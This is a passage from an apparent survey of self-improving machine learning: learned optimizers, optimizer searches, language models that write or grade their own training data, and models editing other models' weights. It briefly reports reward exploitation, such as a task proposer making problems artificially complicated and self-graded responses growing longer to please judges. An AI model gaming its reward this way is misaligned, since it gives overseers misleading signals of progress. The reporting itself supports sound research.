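VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to train a general-purpose optimizer. Meta-training ran for four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or about 4,000 TPU-months in total. The training tasks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. VeLO trained each model to completion, and the outer loop then scored VeLO by the model's final loss.

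VeLO is partly a hypernetwork. For each weight matrix in the model, an LSTM with 512 units generates the weights of a tiny network with four units per layer, which computes the matrix's updates. The large network runs once per matrix and only the tiny one runs for every weight, so the extra computation stays small. The user sets the total number of training steps but not the step size. VeLO learned to start with a small step size, increase it, and reduce it again towards the end of training.

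VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 small tasks in a benchmark. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. It also beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks, even after Metz and colleagues tried 1,000 NAdamW settings for each one.

These tasks resembled the ones in VeLO's meta-training. VeLO did worse relative to ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights, and it was unstable when training a language model with 8 billion. Its performance got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its meta-training. It had trouble continuing a run past its planned end, and in one test it failed to train a network to make a simulated four-legged robot walk.

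In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, using four larger tasks from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Adam reached the target for training performance on all four tasks within the time limit, while VeLO reached it on only one. When they set VeLO's input for the expected number of steps to three-quarters of its earlier value, it reached the target on a different task instead. This input therefore needed tuning, although VeLO was supposed to need none.

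VeLO did better on held-out data, where it reached three of the four targets, more than any hand-designed optimizer. Rezk and colleagues suggest that it avoided overfitting partly because it fitted the training data less well. If so, its success was partly accidental, since it was meta-trained to reach low training loss. The VeLO paper had reported matching or beating tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons tasks, but Rezk and colleagues think their default schedule for reducing Adam's step size may have been better than the tuned version. Four tasks are too few to judge VeLO in general, but the results cast doubt on whether its speed on small tasks could justify the compute used to train it.

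### Cheaper optimizers for larger models

Later researchers tried to improve learned optimizers while using much less meta-training. In 2024 Benjamin Thérien and colleagues introduced μLO, which scales updates according to the model's width, so that an optimizer trained on narrow networks also works on wider ones. Celo, from 2025, learned when to change the step size as well as how to compute updates. It needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training, but it didn't generalise to large models. PyLO, also from 2025, made learned optimizers available in PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train networks.

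*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) leaves the step size and its schedule to the user. Its optimizer network has two layers of eight units, and meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. Celo2 rescales every update to a standard size, so the network determines only the update's direction. It trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the models used in meta-training, without becoming unstable. It reached a lower loss than VeLO and a tuned AdamW, the version of Adam most often used for language models.

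Much of Celo2 is not learned, however. For weight matrices, it borrows a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Muon computes a running average of the gradients, then adjusts it so that a few strong directions don't dominate the update. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in adjusting the learned network's output instead of the running average. On a language model with 124 million weights, the final loss was 3.3559 with the network and 3.3564 without it. The learned version had a lower loss for most of the run, but the final difference is negligible. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam and took about 1.3 times as long to run.

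Huang and colleagues improved meta-training with a method called ELO. Most meta-training starts each run from random weights, so much of it is spent on the easy early steps. ELO saves the model at the point in a run where its loss was lowest and often restarts from there. The optimizer is also trained to imitate a hand-designed one at first, then gradually shifts to reducing the loss directly. Meta-training took less than 7 GPU-hours. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where "Small network" is the simple design described at the start of this section.

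| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Small network | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Small network with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO therefore helped the weaker design far more than the stronger one. Celo2 with ELO also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues conclude that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than the best hand-designed ones, and suspect that four tiny image tasks are too few.

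*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) reduced meta-training to 0.87 GPU-hours. Its optimizer stores averages of the gradients from different periods of the training run and learns how much of each to use. It beat Adam at default settings on small language, image and graph models. On a small GPT model, however, its loss was only 0.4% lower than Adam's (4.250 against 4.268), and each step took 2.3 times as long. This gain is too small to justify the extra time, in which Adam could have run more than twice as many steps.

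### Optimizers that train optimizers

Adam or another hand-designed rule normally trains learned optimizers in an outer loop. If learned optimizers took over that role, they could help improve themselves. Metz and colleagues ran the first test of this in 2020. They took a learned optimizer that Adam had meta-trained on about 6,000 tasks and used it in place of Adam to train new optimizers of the same design from random weights.

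For 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizers improved about as fast under the original optimizer as under Adam. This was impressive generalisation, because none of the original optimizer's 6,000 training tasks involved training an optimizer. After that, the new optimizers got worse and training diverged, possibly because the original optimizer had been trained on runs of 10,000 steps. The test also covered only one generation, since the original optimizer stayed fixed and the new ones didn't go on to train others.

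In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) had a population of learned optimizers train one another.

1. Create ten optimizers with random weights, and pick a member of the population to train each one.
2. Let the optimizers practise on a wide range of tasks while their trainers update their weights.
3. About every three hours, compare two optimizers on 100 tasks and keep the better one's weights, together with its choice of trainer.
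4. Half the time, switch to a different trainer at random.

At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, because the optimizers training them were no better than they were. After several days they were about as good as Adam with one step size for all tasks. They were then also better at training optimizers, so progress sped up. By the end of the ten-day run, they outperformed Adam with a step size tuned separately for each task.

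This was a real feedback loop, because the improved optimizers did the training that improved them further. But the acceleration is less remarkable than it sounds, because random optimizers train so badly that progress was bound to speed up once any of them worked. Metz and colleagues didn't train a similar population with Adam, so we can't tell from the experiment whether self-training ever became faster than training with Adam. Self-training probably didn't save computation overall, since ten days on 500,000 processor cores is about 13,700 core-years, and training the 2020 optimizer with Adam took about 5,000.

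Metz and colleagues don't report the gains levelling off, but the run stopped after ten days, so it isn't known how much further improvement would have continued. They also measured performance only on the kinds of task used in training. An evolutionary selection process designed by people still determined which optimizers survived.

The 2022 tests with VeLO were larger and less successful. VeLO trained some small optimizers at least as well as tuned Adam did, though one of these runs diverged. When it trained a small version of its own design, the run was unstable until Metz and colleagues averaged the gradients over four times as many tasks, and even then VeLO lagged behind well-tuned Adam.

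Metz and colleagues then repeated VeLO's full meta-training on about 4,000 machines, using VeLO as the outer-loop optimizer. The new optimizer improved quickly and matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks, but training diverged after about 500 outer steps, even though VeLO's own training tasks had included training other learned optimizers. VeLO worked better on the older design from 2020, which kept improving over a three-day run. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

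Even if the loop were stable, training each optimizer faster would not necessarily make it better. A learned optimizer that needs half as many steps as Adam would finish training its successor sooner, but a successor with the same design and training tasks may end up no better than the one Adam would eventually have produced.

The newest methods still rely on hand-designed optimizers. Huang and colleagues used AdamW in the outer loop and got their best results by having the simple network imitate Adam and having Celo2 imitate Muon. But meta-training now takes hours on a single GPU, so researchers could test many generations in a row with a tiny fraction of the compute used in the VeLO experiment.

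### Optimizers discovered as formulas

Researchers can also search for a better optimizer among short programs. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started with 1,000 copies of AdamW, written as a program. In each round, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one and made a random change to the copy, such as inserting a line or altering a constant. The new program then replaced the oldest one in the population. To test each program, the search used it to train a small model for less than 20 minutes. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days, a small fraction of the compute used to meta-train VeLO, and ran on older chips.

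After the search, Chen and colleagues simplified the best program. The result, Lion, is short enough to write out:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − α(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here g is the gradient and m is a running average of past gradients. The term λw pulls each weight slightly towards zero. If m = 0.5 and g = −2, then 0.9m + 0.1g = 0.25 and u = 1. A gradient of −6 would make the sum −0.15 and change u to −1. The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from the pull towards zero, every weight moves by the same amount. This makes the choice of step size particularly important, according to the survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026). Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two.

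Lion raised the accuracy of vision transformers on ImageNet by up to two percentage points, and in one case it needed a fifth of the computation for pretraining. Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But on some large language and image-text datasets, its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant.

Another problem with the search was that, in some runs, the programs kept scoring better on small tasks while getting worse on tasks about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore used progressively larger tasks to choose among the best programs. They argue that programs are easier to analyse and transfer than neural networks, and Lion did work on much larger models than those in the search. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that another evolutionary search independently arrived at sign-based updates, but its test runs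 lasted only 500 steps.

Neither learned optimizers nor Lion has replaced hand-designed update rules in leading language models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring models of the time, and every optimizer their developers had disclosed was a version of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

Finding Lion did not make the search better at finding the next optimizer, because the changes were random and the selection rule stayed fixed. A language model can make changes that are less random. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a language-model agent modified Muon over more than 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time. Its best version, which rescales the running average before Muon's matrix adjustment, lowered perplexity by about 5% from Muon's but doubled the memory needed for the optimizer. Because the agent is a trained network, a better optimizer could help train a better agent,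 but the experiments did not go on to do this.

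## Language models that choose their own training data

A language model can also influence its training by writing the examples it trains on, without changing the optimizer. It produces text, and sometimes settings such as the step size, and ordinary gradient descent then computes the new weights. The model never writes the weights itself, whereas a hypernetwork can output an adapter in one pass, and Fan and colleagues used a model to edit weights without gradients.

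Better weights can lead to better training examples, which can lead to even better weights. The hard part is deciding which examples are worth training on.

### Learning from correct answers

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and thousands of questions with answers but no worked solutions.

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
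2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to the right answer.
3. For the other questions, the program gives the model the right answer as a hint, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
4. Gradient descent trains the original GPT-J on all the successful reasoning, without the hints.
5. The newly trained model starts the next round.

Because training always restarts from the original weights, one round can help the next only through the examples it produces. Accuracy on two-digit addition still rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of sums with numbers of up to five digits right. On multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, it scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained on the answers alone and 73.0% for a model 30 times larger.

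Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until the scores stopped rising. On school mathematics problems, 36 rounds without hints brought accuracy to 10.1%, and 10 more with hints brought it to 10.7%. The loop stalls because a question the model can't solve adds nothing to the training data. In the end, only 28.7% of the mathematics questions contributed training data.

The program also checks only the answer, so it can keep bad reasoning. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's attempts more varied, more attempts reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the models trained on them performed worse.

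### SEAL's two loops

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which trains a model to write good training data, whereas STaR trains a model to answer questions. The model produces a self-edit, which is text containing training examples, training settings or both. In the main experiment, the model was meant to absorb a passage well enough to answer questions about it from memory.

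1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. Gradient descent trains a low-rank adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers against reference answers.
4. The system tries five self-edits for each of 50 passages and keeps the best one for each passage.
5. It fine-tunes the model to produce self-edits like the 50 winners, and the next round begins.

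The inner loop trains and tests the adapter, and the outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. In an interview with MIT News, Zweiger compared a good self-edit to a study sheet with the right length and variety of information.

The outer loop is slow because scoring a self-edit requires training a model on it. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round has 750 tests, three per self-edit, and takes about six hours on two H100 graphics chips. Zweiger and colleagues tried more elaborate forms of reinforcement learning, but training became unstable.

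### Passages and puzzles

The passages came from SQuAD, a set of texts with questions about them. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on 200 new passages and 974 questions.

| Training data for the adapter | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before SEAL | 39.7% |
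| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and the model's implications, after SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so how the model restated the information mattered a great deal. SEAL raised the model's score by 7.3 points. Its lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 is only about seven questions, too few to show that SEAL's data were better.

When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model, before any SEAL training, to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications, accuracy was 49.4%, above the 47.0% SEAL reached with the original prompt. Two rounds of SEAL with the new prompt raised accuracy to 55.6%, so the outer loop and the human-chosen prompt both helped.

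The second experiment used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. Each self-edit contained only the model's choices of whether to add altered copies of the examples, such as rotated or flipped grids, what step size to use, how many passes to make through the data and which tokens to count towards the loss. The model, which had 1 billion weights, practised on 11 puzzles and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones.

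Without any weight changes, the model solved none of the eight new puzzles. Its self-edits led to a correct solution 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% of the time afterwards. The second figure represents only 29 successes in 40 attempts, on puzzles selected because they were known to be solvable with good settings. The model had learned to choose much better settings, but a single configuration designed by people solved all eight puzzles.

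Pari told VentureBeat that larger models write more useful self-edits and that the team had not tested whether the skill carries over to entirely new domains.

### What happens after two rounds

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran SEAL for four rounds with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They left the original passage out of the training data so that any gain had to come from text the model wrote. In another version, the model also wrote the instruction for producing the data and chose the training settings, using a record of the best and worst earlier instructions.

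| Accuracy on new passages | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zweiger: implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% | – | – |
| Zweiger: long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% | – | – |
| Zweiger: rewrites | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% | – | – |
| Zweiger: questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% | – | – |
| Cheong: implications | 20.3% | 26.3% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
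| Cheong: rewrites | 50.3% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| Cheong: model's own instructions | 4.4% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% |

In Zweiger and colleagues' experiments, the second round clearly helped with two of the four prompts and made little difference with the other two. They also report diminishing returns from further rounds. In Cheong and colleagues' runs, implications levelled off and rewrites got worse every time. The rewrites also became shorter, perhaps because selection favoured brief, safe ones that left out facts.

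The model's own instructions did badly at first because it chose too large a step size. The record of past attempts helped it recover, but its instructions never did as well as the rewriting prompt that people had written. The five instructions it proposed in each round also became nearly identical. Their similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means the same text, so the outer loop had almost no variety to select from.

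Besides the missing passage, Cheong and colleagues departed from SEAL by using a model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, keeping two self-edits per passage instead of one, and reusing training settings meant for an older model. Any of these differences could have contributed to the decline.

### Forgetting after successive edits

The accuracy figures above come from adapters that each started from the same model and learned only one passage. Zweiger and colleagues also applied eight self-edits in a row to one model and retested it on the earlier passages after each edit. SEAL's reward did nothing to discourage forgetting, and accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually as the edits accumulated, though it never collapsed.

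Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, added a penalty for forgetting. In their method, SCoL, the model reads a passage and names up to ten of its own layers, and gradient descent then trains adapters in those layers only. The reward is accuracy on the new passage minus a chosen factor times the average drop in accuracy on earlier passages. With a factor of 1, an edit that gets 60% on the new passage but lowers accuracy on earlier ones by an average of 15 points scores 45, less than the 55 scored by an edit that gets 55% and causes no forgetting.

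During training, the system tries ten choices of layers for each passage, keeps the best resulting model and moves on to the next passage, for 50 passages in a row. Each edit therefore changes the model that will choose the next one. SCoL learned and retained more than ordinary fine-tuning on one passage after another. It selected few layers, and tended to choose those where small changes affect the loss most.

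In SCoL, the model chooses only which of its layers to update. A separate, frozen model trained with SEAL wrote the training texts in advance. Wang and colleagues ran just two rounds of 50 passages. Each round improved the weights it had started from, not the weights trained on the passages, so the model kept its skill at choosing layers for the next round but not what it had learned from the passages.

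Another remedy is to store new knowledge in unused weights, which reduces the need to overwrite old knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that alternates between normal use and a "sleep" phase. During sleep, it activates unused weights and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have recently learned. It then writes its own practice data, guided by reinforcement learning. However, the supply of unused weights has to keep growing as long as the model keeps learning.

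### When the model marks its own work

STaR and SEAL both need reference answers, which don't exist for requests such as "write a polite reply to this email". In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own responses instead. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, wrote four responses to each request and gave each a score out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the new model wrote and graded the next batch of responses.

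The starting model, trained on examples from people, won 9.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4. This rose to 15.4% after one round of self-training and 20.4% after two. Most other methods use a fixed test to choose training data, but here the model did the grading and got slightly better at it. When it compared two responses, it agreed with human rankings 78.7% of the time at first, 80.4% after one round, and 81.7% after two.

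The gains were uneven, however, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Responses also became more than twice as long, and judges often favour longer ones. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the model was mainly learning to use its existing knowledge better, and expected the gains to level off.

Later experiments support that expectation. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran four rounds of self-rewarding, with a correction for length, on a smaller model. Its win rates were 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last round added only 0.6 points. Training the model's grading as well raised the final win rate to 39.4%, with a gain of 4 points in the last round. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of a model that graded itself rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9% in the third round, though reusing the same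 requests in each round may have contributed to the drop.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case of self-grading, in which a model's reward for a response is the log of the probability it already gives that response. Training shifts probability towards responses the model already favours. Suppose it gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and each round squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. A's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. This makes the model right more often if A is correct, but wrong more often if B is. Accuracy can rise only to the level the model would have reached by always giving its most probable answer. A model that writes out a critique can exceed this limit, because it may notice a mistake it made while answering.

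### Self-set tasks with an outside checker

An outside checker helps because it doesn't share the model's errors. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and 30 are right. If a judge accepts all the right ones but also 49 of the 70 wrong ones, only 38% of the resulting training data is correct. If it accepts just 7 of the wrong ones, 81% is correct, and with a perfect checker, all of it is. Even the weak judge's selection is more accurate than the model's usual output, but most of it is still wrong.

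Even a perfect checker is of little use once the model has solved every problem it can, so several systems also have the model set new problems. In Absolute Zero (2025), one language model proposes coding tasks and solves them, with no tasks supplied by people, and running the code determines the right answer. The checker is less independent in Self-Questioning Language Models. According to *SPELL* (2025), the model that proposes a coding task in that system also writes the tests for it, and for arithmetic questions, agreement among the model's own answers determines which answer counts as correct.

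*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested which checks matter when a model proposes programs and predicts their outputs. Without a check on which tasks enter the training data, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward tried. It collapsed faster when the reward for proposing programs used the true outputs while the reward for predicting outputs came only from the model itself. The same happened in a very simple programming language, so quirks of running Python code were not the cause.

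Even after a system filters out bad tasks, the remaining ones may not help the solver learn. Most systems reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds, so that tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that the proposer learns to exploit this reward by making problems artificially complicated. These problems are suitably difficult but useless for learning, and the solver's progress levels off.

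A formal proof is the strictest check on a program, because unit tests can miss errors. For example, a program that only reverses a list passes a test that asks it to sort (2, 1). *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) had a model set itself programming tasks in Rust and accepted a solution only with a formal proof that it met the specification for every input. Performance improved steadily with more rounds and more self-set tasks, which is better evidence of lasting gains than any of the self-graded methods provide. Proposing varied tasks of suitable difficulty was still important, and few kinds of work have specifications that a computer can check this way.

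*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to agents that carry out long tasks in simulated environments. The proposer first explores an environment and records the states it passes through as checkpoints, so a program can verify partial progress as well as the final result. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve using everyday apps, a 30-billion-weight agent trained this way succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for one trained on tasks written by people. Training on human-written tasks worked better when it followed self-play. People still had to build the environment, which determines the tasks a model can set and the results a program can check.

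## Language models that edit a weaker model's weights without training

In weight-space programming, a language model works out what a network's weights do and changes them itself, without gradients or a training loop. SEAL, by contrast, writes its own training data but leaves gradient descent to compute the new weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT, 2 November 2026) introduced the term and reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, had edited about one in every 6,000 of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Other researchers repeated the experiment within weeks, and some found ways to get a similar gain with far fewer resources.

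### How Astra found the edit

The small model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this thinking mode it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its responses hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the model's mathematics. Astra had practice problems and could inspect the weights in Python. It could also run the model 50 times, with each run covering up to hundreds of examples. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it.

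For every token, Qwen3.5-0.8B keeps a list of 1,024 numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to this list. In the part of the layer that Astra edited, the output is a weighted sum of a matrix's columns. Each column belongs to one hidden unit, whose activity determines how much of the column the layer adds. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) uses the published logs to explain what Astra did.

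1. It wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair was productive reasoning, and the other was a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran the model on all eight texts and recorded the hidden states at one layer.
3. It averaged the hidden states over the looping texts and over the productive texts, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length one. This gave u, the direction in which the hidden state moves when the model loops.
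4. In layers 15 and 19, it changed selected columns w to reduce or reverse what they add along u:

w ← w − α(uᵀw)u

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1). Then uᵀw = 2, so this unit pushes the hidden state towards looping whenever it is active. With α = 1, the new column is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. With α = 6, the new column is (−5.2, −8.6). Its component along u is −10, so the unit now pushes the hidden state away from looping five times as strongly as it previously pushed it towards looping.

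Astra chose the columns and the value of α by trial and error, with a fresh batch of practice problems for each test.

| Change to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns edited with α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns edited with α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns edited with α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

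The random direction barely helped, so the improvement depended on u. Reversing the push worked better than removing it, probably because other layers still pushed towards looping.

The final edit changed the 64 columns in each layer that added most to u on looping text, a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. The change within each layer is a single outer product, like one write in a fast-weight network, but permanent.

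Finding u took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and α took about eight hours. The whole attempt lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*).

### Removing an obstacle or adding ability

The edited model did better at more than mathematics.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
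| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 responses that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Astra had only mathematics problems to practise on, so it's unlikely that the edit taught the model to follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that looping had been spoiling the model's answers to all kinds of questions. Takehi and colleagues also describe the edit as removing an obstacle. When they had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier (2026) notes this result in a review of the evidence in *Weight-Space Programming*.

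Qwen3.5-0.8B can also answer without the long reasoning. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that the unedited model scores 41.0% on MATH-500 with thinking mode switched off, so changing that setting gives most of the headline gain. The model with Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's test, about 11 points more than the unedited model with thinking off, probably because it could finish longer reasoning.

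In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra edit two Qwen models, with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights, in 16 separate runs using seven benchmarks. In one run, Astra raised the smaller model's MATH-500 score from 8.4% to 37.8% by changing 1,023 weights in a single column. It chose the direction of this change by contrasting the model's internal representations of words that express doubt, such as "Wait" and "Maybe", with those of words that signal progress, such as "Therefore".

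This mathematics edit also raised the score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 20.1 points. An edit that Astra made specifically for SciBench raised it by only 17.1 points. One would expect this if both edits mainly removed the same obstacle. On 64 harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model got none right before or after the mathematics edit.

The 9-billion-weight model already scored 97.7% on MATH-500, and editing didn't improve that score. One candidate edit gained almost 30 points on a practice batch but lowered the test score to 97.35%. Astra had rejected that edit without seeing the test result. Editing did raise the model's scores by 1.9 points on IFEval and 3.0 on SciBench.

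In these runs, the editor also applied the acceptance test. It used one batch of practice problems to find an edit, retested the edit on new problems, and decided whether to keep it. In six of the 16 runs, it kept the original weights. For example, an edit to the larger model first raised its score by 6.25 points on practice questions about graduate-level science, but on 360 further answers the number correct fell from 261 to 259.

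The search is also unreliable. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run twice, the gains were 5.0 and 27.3 points. In the MIT study, a search with a budget of 25 model runs instead of 50 reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. Takehi and colleagues tried each budget only once, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to luck.

### Cheaper ways to stop the loops

Barry realised that most of Astra's eight-hour search amounted to a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer minimises a total subject to linear limits. If v lists how much of u to add to each column and h lists the activity of the hidden units at some token, the edit adds (v · h)u to the hidden state. The linear program looks for the smallest v, measured by the sum of its absolute values, that meets two conditions as nearly as possible:

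- At looping tokens, v · h is at most −δ, so the edit pushes away from looping by at least a set amount.
- At productive tokens, v · h stays between −ε and ε, so the edit has almost no effect.

Minimising this sum tends to set most entries of v to zero, so the same calculation determines which columns to change and by how much. Each solution took about a minute. With Astra's direction u and eight columns per layer, the resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and changed about an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit, which scored 50.9% in the same test.

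Barry also tried a direction computed from the model's own looping and productive responses, which scored 47.8%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's real responses. Barry's program used the two layers that Astra had picked, so it replaced only the longest part of the search.

Syed used ordinary gradient descent instead. The unedited model answered practice problems with thinking mode off, and Syed kept the correct answers as training data. A program then found the weights with the largest gradients on this data and trained only those. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised the thinking-mode score from 15.4% to 39.0%. Larger edits raised it to as much as 45.5%. Training took two to nine minutes on one graphics chip, and 50 examples were enough.

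The choice of weights mattered in edits of 1,398 weights, where random ones reached only 16.3%. In edits of 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random ones worked about as well as chosen ones. Astra changed only a tiny share of the model's weights, but the looping is evidently easy to stop by changing that many.

Under the MIT test conditions, the model solved 39.5% of problems within about 4,000 tokens with Syed's 1,398-weight edit, compared with 6.7% with Astra's. At the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit led 52.1% to 45.7%. Syed's edit acts largely like a constant push to finish sooner, while Astra's acts more strongly when the model is looping. The model finished more of its responses with Syed's edit (88%, compared with 68% with Astra's), but a smaller share of the finished ones were right (52%, compared with 77%).

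Adding a larger gradient edit at half strength to Astra's edit raised the score to 62.2% and halved the average number of tokens. Syed chose the strength using the same test, so this score is slightly inflated, but adding the gradient edit at quarter strength also reached 59.8%. Astra had therefore found a useful change that this gradient training had missed, although gradient descent alone could produce most of the improvement in minutes.

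### New tasks from sixteen examples

Besides repairing a fault such as a loop, an edit can make a model perform a task it wasn't performing before. Skianis and Likas (2026) tested this in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. For each of six simple tasks, they gave four leading language models 16 examples and asked them to edit a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to do the task without examples in its prompt. The tasks included giving a word's opposite, translating a word into French and doubling a number.

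| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited model, no examples | 0.3% |
| Unedited model, 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
| Four types of gradient training on the 16 examples | 86.5–88.2% |
| Edits by the four language models, finished runs | 88.5–93.0% |

When Skianis and Likas included editing runs that ran out of turns, the four editors scored between 80.5% and 92.6%, and one fell below gradient training. The editors also had prior knowledge of the tasks and often wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the original 16 examples, GPT-6 Astra dropped to 81.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 85.8%, both slightly below gradient training.

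Most of the edits relied on abilities the small model already had. Examples in a prompt shift the hidden state in a direction that makes the model perform the task. The editors measured this shift and wrote it into the weights, often using only a few hidden units. A unit's incoming weights act as a key that matches the format of the prompt, and its outgoing weights act as the value that adds the shift.

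Such a key responds only to the format it was made for. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy with edits by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13%. On the same rephrased prompt, accuracy was 89% with examples in the prompt and 48% after gradient training of a similarly small number of weights. In another experiment, they showed the editor four wordings and told it they would score its work on all of them. Average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. The edits had therefore failed on other wordings largely because of what the editors were asked to optimise, though fixing this took much larger edits.

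The editors did improve the small model's arithmetic beyond what it could do from examples. With 16 examples in its prompt, the model added seven to a number correctly 84% of the time, and after Astra's edits it was always correct. In a version without labelled examples, Gemini wrote circuits that processed the digits one at a time. These were always correct on numbers Gemini hadn't seen, but each used about ten million weights, and one raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text to more than 750,000, which means it could hardly predict text. An editor can add an ability if it knows an exact procedure for it, but the edit may damage the model's other abilities.

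### Networks written from nothing

Writing a complete network avoids this problem because there is no existing network to damage. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the source code of three miniature video games and asked for the weights of a network to play each one. Astra had to write all the weights in a single reply, without running code. The network for Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, had 20,486 weights.

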